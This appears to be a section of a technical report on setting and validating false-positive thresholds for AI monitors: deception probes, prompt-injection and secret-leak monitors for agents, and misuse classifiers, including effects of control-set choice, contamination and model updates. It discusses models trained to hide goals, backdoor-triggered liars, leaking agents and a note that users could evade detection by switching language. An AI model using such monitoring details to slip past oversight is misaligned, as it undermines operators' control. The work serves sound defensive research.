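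When a test does produce alarms, a tester can estimate the uncertainty with a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole conversations, with all their turns, at random with replacement and recalculates the FPR. Yeadon and colleagues used this method because each of their 79 questions had three solutions, which shared the same difficulty. Another option is the clustered standard error, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes as a sliding scale between counting each cluster as a single observation and counting every item separately.

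These methods become less reliable with few clusters. Anglin simulated a classifier that was right about 90% of the time, tested on 20 people with about 30 texts each. Intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so in 93.0% of simulations when they used the effective sample size, in 94.7% after a further correction for the small number of people, and in 91.7% with a version of the cluster bootstrap. The classifier's error rate of about 10% is far higher than a monitor's should be. At very low rates, the ordinary bootstrap fails if no conversation contains an alarm, because no resample will contain one either and the upper limit will be zero.

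### One, three, five or ten attempts

Gao's main AgentDojo test ran each case ten times with different random seeds and treated the whole set of attempts as one alarm unit. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt, in which the agent did not carry out the planted instructions, scored above the threshold. It counted as a detection if any unsafe attempt did. Gao then reused the scores with only the first one, three or five attempts per case, and set a new threshold each time. For an FPR limit of 10%, the results were:

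| Attempts per case | Cases with a safe attempt | Cases with an unsafe attempt | Text monitor, FPR / recall | Combined monitor, FPR / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 14 | 8.8% / 64.3% | 11.8% / 64.3% |
| 3 | 55 | 31 | 12.7% / 74.2% | 10.9% / 71.0% |
| 5 | 66 | 33 | 12.1% / 66.7% | 10.6% / 66.7% |
| 10 | 75 | 38 | 20.0% / 57.9% | 20.0% / 57.9% |

Each row has its own threshold, so the FPR doesn't compound as in the formula. More safe attempts push up the highest benign score, so recalibration tends to raise the threshold and lower recall. At the stricter 5% limit, the text monitor detected five of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt, but only two of 38 with ten. The counts are too small to say how much of that drop would recur.

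The one-attempt row is relevant to a service that runs each task once, and measures how often a task raises a false alarm. The ten-attempt row is relevant to a system that may retry a task, and measures how often at least one safe attempt in the set raises an alarm. The cases counted also change. With ten attempts, 31 cases had both safe and unsafe attempts and so counted towards both FPR and recall, which cannot happen with one attempt. None of the rows describes a system that stops at its first alarm, because such a system would not make the later attempts.

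Even the one-attempt row depends on which attempt Gao used. When each of the ten seeds was evaluated separately, the text monitor's recall at the 10% limit ranged from 4.8% to 94.4%. At the 5% limit, only four of the ten seeds had enough calibration cases to set a threshold. Gao made these comparisons after the main test and warns against using them to choose an alarm unit.

### Calls and episodes in a study of leaking agents

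*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* shows what happens when an alarm stops an agent instead of sending one step for review. In each episode, an agent holds a secret, such as a software access token, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for the secret over as many as 20 rounds. Some agents eventually leak it, while others refuse throughout. In control episodes, the second agent never asks for the secret.

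A probe scores each call to the model before the model writes its public reply or uses a tool. The main threshold, set on development data, flagged 5% of control calls. A stricter threshold was meant to flag about one refusing episode in 20. The table gives the results on test episodes for Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b.

| Model and threshold | Leaking episodes flagged by the first leak | Calls flagged in refusing episodes | Refusing episodes flagged |
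|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, per call | 33 of 38 (87%) | 5.5% | 30 of 51 (59%) |
| Qwen3-32B, per episode | 10 of 38 (26%) | 0.1% | 2 of 51 (4%) |
| gpt-oss-20b, per call | 14 of 30 (47%) | 2.4% | 7 of 27 (26%) |
| gpt-oss-20b, per episode | 6 of 30 (20%) | 0.2% | 1 of 27 (4%) |

For Qwen3-32B, an alarm rate of 5.5% per call produced at least one alarm in well over half of the refusing episodes. The paper calculates that independent alarms at 5% per call would occur in 69% of episodes of the median length, 23 calls. The actual figure was lower because alarms clustered, with 77 flagged calls in 30 episodes. Alarms were also common in ordinary traffic, occurring in 12 of the 19 control episodes.

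Reducing the share of refusing episodes flagged from 59% to 4% also eliminated most of the recall. The per-episode thresholds were chosen on the test episodes, so the table illustrates the trade-off but doesn't test a threshold fixed in advance. Development data for gpt-oss-20b showed a similar pattern. The threshold that flagged 5% of control calls caught most leaking calls, while one that flagged about 5% of control episodes caught about a third of leaking episodes. A per-episode threshold set on the probe's own training episodes failed, flagging 29% of refusing Qwen3-32B test episodes.

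Recall also depends on the alarm unit. The study also tested Jev, a commercial language model that read the transcript with the secret masked. At a threshold that flagged 4.8% of calls in refusing episodes, Jev caught 10 of the 38 leaking calls (26%). Counted by episode, it caught 28 of 38 (74%), because an alarm on any earlier call also counted. But it also flagged 61% of refusing episodes, so much of that 74% came from alarms that would have occurred without a leak. Per-episode recall should always be reported with per-episode FPR.

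The paper recommends a low threshold, set per call, for sending individual calls to a further check, and a high one, set per episode, for stopping the agent. The further check must use information that the probe doesn't have. When the study stopped an agent only if the probe and a text detector both flagged the same call, the best pairing caught nine of the 38 leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught ten at the same limit on refusing episodes.

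A per-episode threshold also needs many more benign episodes than a per-call threshold does. The Qwen3-32B development data had 78 episodes in which nobody asked for the secret, including those where the agent worked alone. If these were independent, the threshold would have to be the highest of the 78 episode scores to guarantee a per-episode FPR of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

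## How the choice of benign data changes the result

A threshold that flags 1% of the benign responses used to calibrate it may flag almost none, or almost half, of another set of benign responses. More calibration data from the same source can't correct this.

### The overall rate as a weighted sum

Real traffic mixes many kinds of benign conversation, and a detector can have a different FPR on each. If kind k makes up a share w_k of the benign traffic and the detector flags a share FPR_k of it, then

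overall FPR = Σ w_k × FPR_k, summed over all kinds

where the shares add up to 1. Suppose 95% of benign conversations are plain chat, of which a detector flags 1%, and 5% are fiction about lying, of which it flags 20%. The overall FPR is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.95%. A team that set the threshold on plain chat alone would expect about 10,000 false alarms in 1,000,000 benign conversations and get 19,500, more than half of them from fiction. If fiction grew to 10% of the traffic, the rate would rise to 2.9% with no change in the detector or the threshold.

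A control set doesn't need the same proportions as the traffic, as long as the team measures the FPR for each kind of text separately and weights each FPR by that kind's share of the traffic. If the team used equal numbers of chats and stories without weighting them, it would report an FPR of 10.5%, more than five times the true figure.

The FPR can also be high in one group even when it is low overall. Gao's text monitor raised two false alarms on the 75 benign AgentDojo test cases at its 5% limit, an FPR of 2.7%. Both came from the 14 cases set in Slack, a workplace chat service, where the FPR was 14.3%. Two alarms are too few to establish that the Slack rate is higher. An operator could limit the FPR in every group instead of the overall FPR, but each group would need its own calibration set. A guarantee at 5% requires at least 59 benign cases, and Gao had 100 across four groups, so at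 most one group could have had enough.

### Generic, topic-related and matched control sets

Control sets for deception detectors differ mainly in how closely they resemble the lies:

- A generic control set contains ordinary answers to everyday requests, such as Alpaca completions. It measures how often the detector flags routine traffic.
- A topic-related control set contains benign text about deception, such as a summary of a fraud trial, a scene in which a character lies, or advice on spotting phishing emails. It tests whether the detector reacts to the subject.
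- A matched control set contains honest answers from the same scenario as the lies, with the same instructions, incentives and question format. It tests whether the detector can tell lies from honest answers when little else differs.

The invented figures below show the share of responses that each of three detectors flags. One detector reacts to any mention of deception, one to role-play under pressure, and one to deception itself. The lies all come from role-plays in which a character has something to hide.

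| Responses | Topic detector | Setting detector | Deception detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday answers | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Benign text about deception | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Honest answers in the role-plays | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| Lies in the role-plays | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With a generic control set, all three detectors have 90% recall at a 1% FPR. The topic-related set reveals the flaw in the topic detector but not the one in the setting detector. Only comparing lies with honest answers in the same role-plays identifies the detector that responds to deception. The topic-related set still helps explain a failure and estimate false alarms from harmless traffic on that subject.

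Hollinsworth and colleagues used a matched comparison for models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. In one test, they varied what the model had been doing just before it was asked about its goal. They compared lies only with honest answers from the same condition, so the change in context alone couldn't separate the two groups. An answer counted as honest only if one language model judged it honest and a monitor did not flag it. This keeps undetected lies out of the honest group, but it may also remove honest answers that look suspicious, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

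### One threshold rule, two opposite errors

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest answers written by four open-weight models. It sets each detector's threshold so that the detector flags 1% of answers in a generic control set, made up of responses to Alpaca instructions. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested new and existing detectors on the benchmark and compared this threshold with thresholds set on honest answers from the same datasets as the lies.

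The clearest failure came from a test about hazardous knowledge. The model sees a multiple-choice question on a dangerous subject and reports only whether it knows the answer. It lies if it denies knowing an answer it has already shown it knows. For Llama-3.3-70B, the test has 139 lies and 2,000 honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on the model's middle-layer activations, using pairs of honest and deceptive instructions as in the 2025 strategic-deception study. The probe generally scored lies higher than honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.936, but flagged none of the lies at the Alpaca threshold.

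Its balanced accuracy was 0.500, so it flagged at most about two of the honest answers. The threshold was therefore above practically every score in the test, honest or not. The highest-scoring 1% of Alpaca answers scored higher than all 139 lies, so any threshold low enough to catch even one of these lies would flag at least 1% of Alpaca answers.

The same rule can also set a threshold far too low. Another probe in the benchmark reads the model's activations at a prefilled answer of "No" to the question "Was your last response deceptive?" On the hazardous-knowledge test, its balanced accuracy at the Alpaca threshold was 0.26. Its FPR therefore exceeded its recall by 48 percentage points, so it flagged at least about 48% of the honest answers. Sampling error in the control set can't explain this. If a threshold is set at the 99th percentile of 2,000 Alpaca responses, the number Al Zami and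 colleagues used, its true FPR on similar responses will be between about 0.6% and 1.5% in 95% of samples.

A generic threshold can work on this test if the probe is good enough. A probe trained on examples from the test itself had a balanced accuracy of 0.95 at the Alpaca threshold, but training it required labelled examples of the lies in question, which an operator usually lacks.

### Six detectors under both thresholds

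Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors on the five Liars' Bench datasets available for Llama. One is the instruction-pair probe described above. Two use a persona direction, the difference between the model's average activations when it plays deceptive roles and when it plays honest ones. The original version has eight deceptive and seven honest roles, and the extended version adds ten roles about knowing or denying something. A fourth detector uses a knowledge direction, which the researchers found by writing the same denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could, then taking the difference in activations. The last two each add a persona direction to the knowledge direction.

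The table gives averages over the five datasets. For the last column, Al Zami and colleagues set a separate cutoff on each dataset so that the detector flagged 1% of that dataset's honest answers.

| Detector | Lies caught, Alpaca threshold | Honest answers flagged, Alpaca threshold | Lies caught, matched cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 28% | 3% | 32% |
| Original persona direction | 38% | 3% | 34% |
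| Extended persona direction | 41% | 3% | 47% |
| Knowledge direction | 34% | 23% | 21% |
| Original persona plus knowledge | 41% | 12% | 32% |
| Extended persona plus knowledge | 47% | 7% | 38% |

At the Alpaca threshold, all six detectors flagged 1% of Alpaca answers but between 3% and 23% of the benchmark's honest answers. Their recall at that threshold was therefore measured at very different false-positive rates on the benchmark. The combination of extended persona and knowledge directions has the highest recall at that threshold, 47%. When the cutoffs are adjusted to give all detectors the same false-positive rate on the honest answers, the combination's recall is 38%, while the extended persona direction alone has 47%.

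With matched cutoffs, the instruction-pair probe and the extended persona direction catch more lies and flag fewer honest answers than with the Alpaca threshold. Both can improve because the results are averages over five datasets. On a single dataset, a lower FPR requires a higher threshold, which can't increase recall. On the hazardous-knowledge test, the Alpaca threshold was so high that neither detector caught anything, and the matched cutoff was lower. On other datasets the Alpaca threshold was too low, and the matched cutoff was higher. On average, the recall gained from lower cutoffs outweighed the recall lost from higher ones, and the false positives removed by higher cutoffs outweighed those added by lower ones.

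However, the detectors miss most lies at a 1% FPR because many honest answers score as high as the lies do. The choice of control set doesn't explain most of these misses. For the instruction-pair probe, setting the threshold on each dataset raised average balanced accuracy only from 0.626 to 0.652, and at another layer it lowered the average from 0.650 to 0.635.

This was true of all four models. The figures below are the best recall among the six detectors with matched cutoffs.

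| Model | Best recall at 1% FPR | Best recall at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 78% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 23% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3% | 17% |

No detector caught half of the lies on any model at a 1% FPR. On Qwen, the best detector caught 3%, compared with 1% for flagging answers at random. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best detector was chosen after seeing the results.

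Matched cutoffs have their own sampling error, because each cutoff is set to flag 1% of the same honest answers used to measure its false-positive rate (FPR). For Llama, one of the five datasets has only 100 honest answers, so its cutoff depends on the top one or two scores and could easily have a true FPR well above 1%. The other four have between 657 and 2,387, so their cutoffs are more reliable.

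### When honest answers use different words

Honest answers from the same scenario can still differ from the lies in ways unrelated to honesty. In the hazardous-knowledge test, 125 of Llama's 139 lies deny knowing the answer, compared with 135 of its 2,000 honest answers, most of which say that the model does know. A rule that flagged every denial would have 90% recall, an FPR of 6.75% and an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. The instruction-pair probe's AUROC is barely higher, at 0.936.

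Al Zami and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the denials. The probe's AUROC dropped from 0.936 to 0.593. They also scored the same answers with 1,000 random directions in the activations, and the top 2.5% had AUROCs of about 0.73 or more, higher than the trained probe's.

The probe did better on answers with exactly the same wording, "I do not know the answer." On 78 lies and 112 honest answers with this wording, its AUROC was 0.779, a little above the upper end of the random directions' range (0.733). This suggests that the probe detects something besides wording, though not necessarily dishonesty. The lies and the honest denials follow different questions, and the activations at the reply still carry information about the question, which is presumably why some random directions separate the groups so well.

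A matched threshold would probably not fix this probe. Flagging 1% of the honest answers means flagging 20. If the probe mostly reacts to denials, all 20 would be among the 135 honest denials, so 15% of honest denials would be flagged. Assuming the scores for honest and lying denials follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.593 would then catch only about 24% of the lying denials. The same calculation for the full test, with its AUROC of 0.936, would have predicted a recall of 43% at a 1% false-positive rate.

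Wording can also make a detector look successful at the generic threshold. One persona direction, which used only the ten new roles, had the highest balanced accuracy of the label-free detectors on this test (0.910) and caught 88% of the lies. It also flagged 95% of the honest denials, but almost none of the answers that claimed knowledge. By the weighted-sum formula, its FPR was (135/2,000) × 95%, or 6.4%, only because honest denials were rare. If half of the honest answers had been denials, the FPR would have been about 47%. A user who asks about subjects the model doesn't know would see an even higher rate.

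Another check is to run the same transcripts through a model that can't be lying in the intended way. Some Liars' Bench models were trained to answer falsely whenever a trigger appears in the conversation. When the trigger was a greeting, the knowledge direction separated their lies from their honest answers with an AUROC of 0.943. But when Al Zami and colleagues ran the same transcripts through the original model, which had not received this training, the AUROC was 0.937. The trigger was visible in the text, so a detector could separate the groups by recognising it. Al Zami and colleagues recommend using such models as a test only when the detector can't already separate the transcripts using the original model.

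### Fiction and honest spokespeople

Natarajan and colleagues found false positives that an Alpaca control set would largely miss. Their standard instruction-pair probe for Gemma 2 9B flagged many harmless examples of fiction, which led them to doubt that it was tracking strategic deception. They cite a 2024 investigation by Levy, which found that similar classifiers mainly distinguished recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. The result shows that a probe's FPR on everyday answers may be a poor guide to its FPR on creative writing, but we can't include it in the weighted sum because Natarajan and colleagues don't give an FPR for fiction.

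In another example, the model answers honestly under pressure. The prompt casts it as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, even by leaving out or playing down information. An airline executive then asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes and failed to address them promptly. The standard probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about overt lies scored it as honest.

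Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may score a truthful answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. Pressure in the prompt could also raise the probe's score for any answer. Either explanation could account for a high score on a single truthful answer. Comparing the scores of truthful and false answers to the same prompt would help tell them apart, because pressure alone should raise both scores about equally.

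Results on the dataset behind this example slightly favour the first explanation. The dataset contains questions whose answers the model knows, asked in situations that give it a reason to lie. The standard probe's AUROC was 0.374, so honest answers scored higher than lies in about 63% of pairs. A probe that responded only to pressure shared by both groups would have an AUROC close to 0.5. However, honest answers and lies may come from different prompts, some of which may apply more pressure than others, so pressure could still account for part of the result.

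The best specialised probe, trained with instructions about lying under pressure, reached an AUROC of 0.697 on this dataset, up from 0.374, but it was chosen after its results on the dataset were known. Natarajan and colleagues describe the improvement as a substantial reduction in the false-positive burden, but they report no FPR or recall at a threshold. If the scores for both classes followed normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.697 would mean a recall of only about 5% at a 1% FPR. Natarajan and colleagues rightly recommend testing probes on scenarios that match the operator's concern, and such a test should include honest answers under the same pressure.

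### A 10% limit that became 18.7%

Even benign cases from the same benchmark can differ enough to break a threshold's guarantee. Gao's activation monitor for AgentDojo used the fifth-largest of 100 benign calibration scores as its threshold, which gave an upper bound of 8.92% on its FPR. On 75 new benign cases, the monitor raised 14 false alarms, a rate of 18.7%. The exact 95% interval for that rate, 10.6% to 29.3%, is entirely above the intended limit of 10%.

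This interval covers chance variation in the test cases but not in the calibration cases, which might have had unusually low scores. Gao's beta-binomial check covers both. If all the benign cases were independent draws from one distribution, the threshold's true FPR would follow a Beta(5, 96) distribution, with an average of about 5%. For any given FPR, the number of false alarms in 75 new cases would follow a binomial distribution. Averaging the binomial probabilities over the Beta distribution gives

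P(K = k) = C(75, k) × B(k + 5, 171 − k) / B(5, 96)

where K is the number of false alarms and B is the beta function. The average number of false alarms is 3.7, and the probability of 14 or more is 0.0017.

We can get the same answer from ranks, without the beta function. Of the 175 benign cases, 18 scored above the threshold, four from the calibration set and 14 from the test set. If all 175 came from the same distribution, the top 18 would be a random selection and would include about ten calibration cases on average. The probability of four or fewer is again 0.0017. Gao set six thresholds of this kind for the activation monitors, two on each of three benchmarks, so the worst of the six could look bad by chance. Multiplying the probability by six to allow for this still gives only about 1%.

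An unlucky calibration set therefore probably doesn't explain the gap. Gao attributes it to a difference between the calibration and test cases. The two sets used different user tasks, while the model, probe and threshold stayed the same. A monitor that read only the text also exceeded the limit, with 15 false alarms, so the problem isn't specific to activation probes.

The calculation can't rule out a second explanation, that the cases were not independent. Gao grouped cases by user task when fitting the monitors, which suggests that several cases share a task. All 14 false alarms scored between the fifth-largest and second-largest calibration scores, and a few tasks with many similar cases could produce such a cluster. If so, the 100 calibration cases held less information than 100 independent ones, and the upper bound of 8.92% was too low. To address either problem, the calibration set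 would need a wider range of tasks, because adding more cases for the same tasks would help little.

Some thresholds transfer better. At the same 10% limit, Gao's activation monitor for high-stakes requests had an FPR of 2.0% on its test set, and the refusal monitor's FPR was also within the limit.

### Choosing between a generic and a matched set

A generic set of benign requests makes studies easier to compare, because any team can run the same public instructions through its own model and easily collect thousands of responses. Everyday requests also resemble much of the traffic to a general chat assistant, so a threshold set on them gives a rough idea of how many flagged responses reviewers would have to check.

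Alpaca resembles real traffic less closely when the model is an agent that works through long tasks with tools, or when its users mostly write fiction. Comparing studies at the same Alpaca FPR can also mislead, because detectors with equal FPRs on Alpaca can have FPRs of 3% and 23% on honest answers given under pressure. If every lie comes from an unusual scenario and every benign response from an ordinary one, a detector can score well by recognising the scenario rather than the lie.

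A matched set removes much of that advantage, so it is the better test of what a probe detects. But it has to be built separately for every scenario, and someone has to decide which answers are honest. Its cutoff also doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate on everyday traffic, as the hazardous-knowledge test showed. An operator can use a scenario's own cutoff only if the system can recognise the scenario when it occurs.

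The operator can combine these uses by setting one threshold on benign responses that represent the service's traffic, then applying it unchanged to each test scenario and reporting the share of lies and the share of honest answers flagged. Al Zami and colleagues similarly recommend reporting detection at a fixed threshold alongside AUROC.

The effect of topic-related text on the overall FPR also depends on its share of the traffic. If a detector flags 20% of fiction about lying and such fiction makes up 0.1% of benign conversations, it adds 0.02 percentage points to the overall FPR. That is negligible with a 1% target but twice the limit with a 0.01% target. In the second case, the operator would have to deal with the fiction first.

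## Building and maintaining a control set from real traffic

The most representative benign items for a service come from its own traffic. However, nobody has labelled that traffic, and it changes over time.

### Drawing the sample

A random sample of conversations has, on average, the same mix of user groups, languages, lengths and tasks as the service's traffic. The sample should cover at least a week, since weekday and weekend users may ask for different things. It should also include many users, since one user's conversations tend to resemble each other.

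The operator should take the sample before any existing filter acts. If the current detector blocks every conversation above its threshold, the completed conversations include none of its false alarms. A new threshold based on those conversations would be too low.

Random sampling finds few items from small groups. If 0.5% of conversations are in Welsh, a random sample of 1,000 includes about five of them, and collecting 299 takes a sample of about 60,000. An operator who can identify languages automatically can use stratified sampling, drawing a separate random sample from each language. The overall FPR is the average of the languages' FPRs, weighted by their shares of benign traffic.

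### When each group needs its own limit

A detector can meet an overall FPR limit and still have a high FPR in a small group. Suppose 2% of benign conversations are in one language, and the detector flags 15% of those and 0.7% of the rest. The overall FPR is 0.99%, which meets a 1% limit.

This may be acceptable if a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. It is much harder to defend if a false alarm blocks the answer or suspends the account, because speakers of that language would face these penalties about 20 times as often as everyone else. Limiting the FPR in each group also keeps the overall FPR under control when the mix of traffic changes. If the FPR is at most 1% in every group, the overall FPR is at most 1% whatever the groups' shares.

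The cost depends on how finely the operator divides the traffic. A 1% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 299 independent benign items in each group. With four user groups, five languages, three length bands and five kinds of task, the options are:

| What the limit covers | Groups | Minimum benign items |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic together | 1 | 299 |
| Each user group, language, length band and task | 17 | 5,083 |
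| The same 17 groups, with 95% confidence in all the limits at once | 17 | 9,860 |
| Every combination of the four | 300 | 89,700 |

The last three rows assume a separate sample for each group. Few operators could label enough data for the last row, so they have to decide which groups matter most.

A single threshold that meets every group's limit has to be as high as the highest threshold any group needs, which lowers recall for the other groups. Separate thresholds avoid this loss, but the system has to recognise the group before it can apply the right one. A user could also switch to the language with the highest threshold to avoid detection.

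### Benign sets for Gemini's misuse probes

At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that read prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They measured the FPR separately on four kinds of benign prompt:

- Ordinary short prompts, including coding and chat traffic with personal information removed. The researchers call these "overtriggering" prompts, since a probe should almost never flag them.
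- Short hard negatives, which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.
- Multi-turn hard negatives, which are synthetic conversations about security that look as if they might lead to an attack but never do.
- Long prompts, which combine a real coding request with whole code repositories and average more than 900,000 tokens.

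They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. Attacks are very rare, so even a small FPR on ordinary prompts would produce many false alarms, while an occasional alarm on a hard negative was acceptable.

The data used to choose the threshold contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so choosing it meant minimising 50 × FPR + 5 × (1 − recall). Under this rule, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if recall rises by at least ten percentage points for each percentage point increase in FPR. The weight of 2 affected the final test score but not the threshold.

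The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of short hard negatives and 11.5% of multi-turn hard negatives. It missed 8.6% of short attacks. Under an earlier version of the rule, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, the same type of probe flagged only 0.21% of ordinary prompts but missed 16.7% of short attacks.

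These weights make priorities clear but don't fix the number of alarms, so an operator with a limited number of reviewers would find a percentile easier to use. Kramár and colleagues also tried fixed FPR cutoffs, but found the resulting jumps in their metric confusing.

The hard-negative rates are uncertain. Most of the reported multi-turn rates are multiples of 1/61, which suggests a test set of 61 conversations. Seven alarms in 61 would give a 95% upper limit of about 20%, so the test provides little evidence about whether the true rate is acceptable.

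The threshold was chosen on ordinary prompts unrelated to coding and tested on ordinary coding prompts, to see whether it would transfer. For deployment, an operator should instead match the mix of calibration prompts to real traffic as closely as possible.

### Short-context probes on long inputs

Length had the largest effect in these tests. All the probes in the table except the last were trained only on short prompts.

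| Probe | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention, weighted average over all tokens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads, highest token scores | 1.12% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe, highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
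| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The two averaging probes have low FPRs on long prompts because they flag almost nothing there, including attacks. MultiMax, which adds up the highest token score from each of 20 scoring rules, called heads, flags too many long prompts, including benign ones.

The selected probe avoids both problems by averaging scores over ten-token windows and using the highest average. It flagged about ten of 812 long benign prompts, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 2.1% on the false-positive rate. Training on long prompts gave similar results but was 22 times as expensive.

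On a control set of short prompts, both the selected probe and MultiMax would have had a false-positive rate of about 1%. An operator whose users submit long documents therefore needs long benign items in the control set, and long positive examples to check recall.

### True cases in the control set

Unlabelled traffic may contain true cases, which push the threshold up. Suppose a threshold flags 1% of a sample of 10,000 conversations, and the 100 it flags include all 50 deceptive conversations in the sample. The other 50 are benign, so the true FPR is 50/9,950, or about 0.5%. The threshold is higher than a 1% FPR requires, so it will miss some lower-scoring deceptive conversations that the intended threshold would have caught.

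The loss is much worse when true cases fill the entire top 1%. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this with probes for harmful prompts. With a clean reference set of 1,000 benign prompts, a 1% threshold caught 35% to 72% of harmful prompts, depending on the model and dataset. When the highest-scoring harmful prompts made up 1% of the reference set, a 1% threshold caught at most 1.7%. This is a worst case, since ordinary contamination would also include lower-scoring cases.

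Contamination matters most when the share of true cases is close to the target FPR. If 100 conversations in a million are deceptive, they can hardly affect a threshold set for a 1% FPR, but they could account for every alarm at a threshold set for 0.01%.

The operator can still put an upper bound on the FPR. If a share b of the traffic is benign, then

flag rate = b × FPR + (1 − b) × recall

The last term can't be negative, so

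FPR ≤ flag rate / b

In the example, the bound is 1%/0.995, or 1.005%. Computing it doesn't require knowing which conversations are deceptive, only a rough estimate of b. If only 90% of the traffic were benign, the bound would still be 1.11%. With a small sample, the operator should use the upper confidence limit on the flag rate instead of the observed rate.

Reviewers can recover much of the lost recall by reading the highest-scoring conversations and removing the true cases. In a sample of 10,000, they might need to read only the top 150 or so. They should keep benign conversations that look suspicious, or the threshold will be too low.

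### Correcting for contamination without reading everything

When review is impractical, an alternative is the statistical correction in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021). It extends the umbrella algorithm, the Neyman-Pearson method that sets a threshold by rank, to data with wrong labels. The correction needs a second set in which true cases are more common, such as conversations that users have reported.

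Let m₀ be the benign share of the control set and m₁ the benign share of the reported set. If a threshold flags a share A of the control set and B of the reported set, then

A = m₀ × FPR + (1 − m₀) × recall

B = m₁ × FPR + (1 − m₁) × recall

Solving for the FPR gives

FPR = A − (1 − m₀)/(m₀ − m₁) × (B − A)

In one of their examples, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for the class to protect (here, benign items) and 2 for the other class. The control set is 85% benign and the second set is 15% benign. A threshold of 2.52 flags 5% of the control set but only about 0.6% of the truly benign items, and its recall is 30%. A threshold with a true FPR of 5% would have a recall of 64%. The 2.52 threshold flags about 25.7% of the second set, and the formula correctly gives an FPR of about 0.6%.

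The full method works as follows:

1. Split the control set into three parts and the second set into two.
2. Train the detector on one part of each set.
3. Score another part of the control set, and calculate an upper bound on A for a threshold at each rank, as in the umbrella algorithm.
4. Use the remaining parts to estimate the correction at each threshold, and set any negative correction to zero.
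5. Subtract the correction from the upper bound, and choose the lowest threshold for which the result is within the FPR limit.

m₀ and m₁ are usually unknown, so Yao and colleagues ask experts for estimates that are sure not to overstate the contamination. Overstating it makes the correction too large, so the threshold's FPR may exceed the limit. Even unbiased estimates can't support a 95% guarantee, because they are often too high by chance. If the experts can't rule out that the control set is perfectly clean, the correction is zero and the method gives the ordinary threshold.

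The equations also assume that true cases have similar scores in both sets. This is doubtful for deception, because the cases users notice and report may be the most obvious ones. Staged role-plays would be even less representative of deception in real traffic.

### Flag rates on production traffic

The upper bound helps interpret a developer's published flag rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an Anthropic paper on a system that blocks attempts to extract dangerous information from its Claude models, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous version. If 0.05% is the share of all traffic refused, and at least 99% of all traffic is benign, the FPR is at most 0.0505%. The refusal rate alone doesn't show how many of the refusals were correct.

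The 0.05% rate is for a two-stage system. In Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an activation probe that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The probe's own FPR could be much higher. For example, if the probe sent 5% of benign exchanges to the classifier and the classifier refused 1% of those, the combined rate would be 0.05%.

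To set the second threshold, an operator needs a control set of benign exchanges that the probe has flagged. These are probably harder to classify than ordinary traffic, so a classifier that refuses 1% of ordinary exchanges might refuse a much larger share of them.

Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the earlier system caused no statistically significant increase in the refusal rate on traffic from Claude's Free and Pro plans. An upper confidence limit on the increase would be more useful, because a test on a small sample can miss a large increase.

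### When the model changes

An update to the monitored model can change a threshold's FPR even if the probe stays the same. Shire and Kim set thresholds for a 1% FPR, replaced each model with a later version, and measured the FPR again on the same benign prompts. Across 18 comparisons, covering 16 updates, the FPR at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. The table below shows four of the comparisons, with the average ratio of the new rate to the old one in the FPR column.

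| Update | FPR ratio | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% to 57.0% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% to 74.1% | 0.978 to 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

In the first row, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the last, false alarms almost disappeared, but recall fell by half. An operator who watched only for extra false alarms would have missed the drop in recall.

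AUROC barely changed because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same but more benign scores cross the threshold. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.33. Even a small change, to a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.1, raises the FPR from 1% to about 3.3%.

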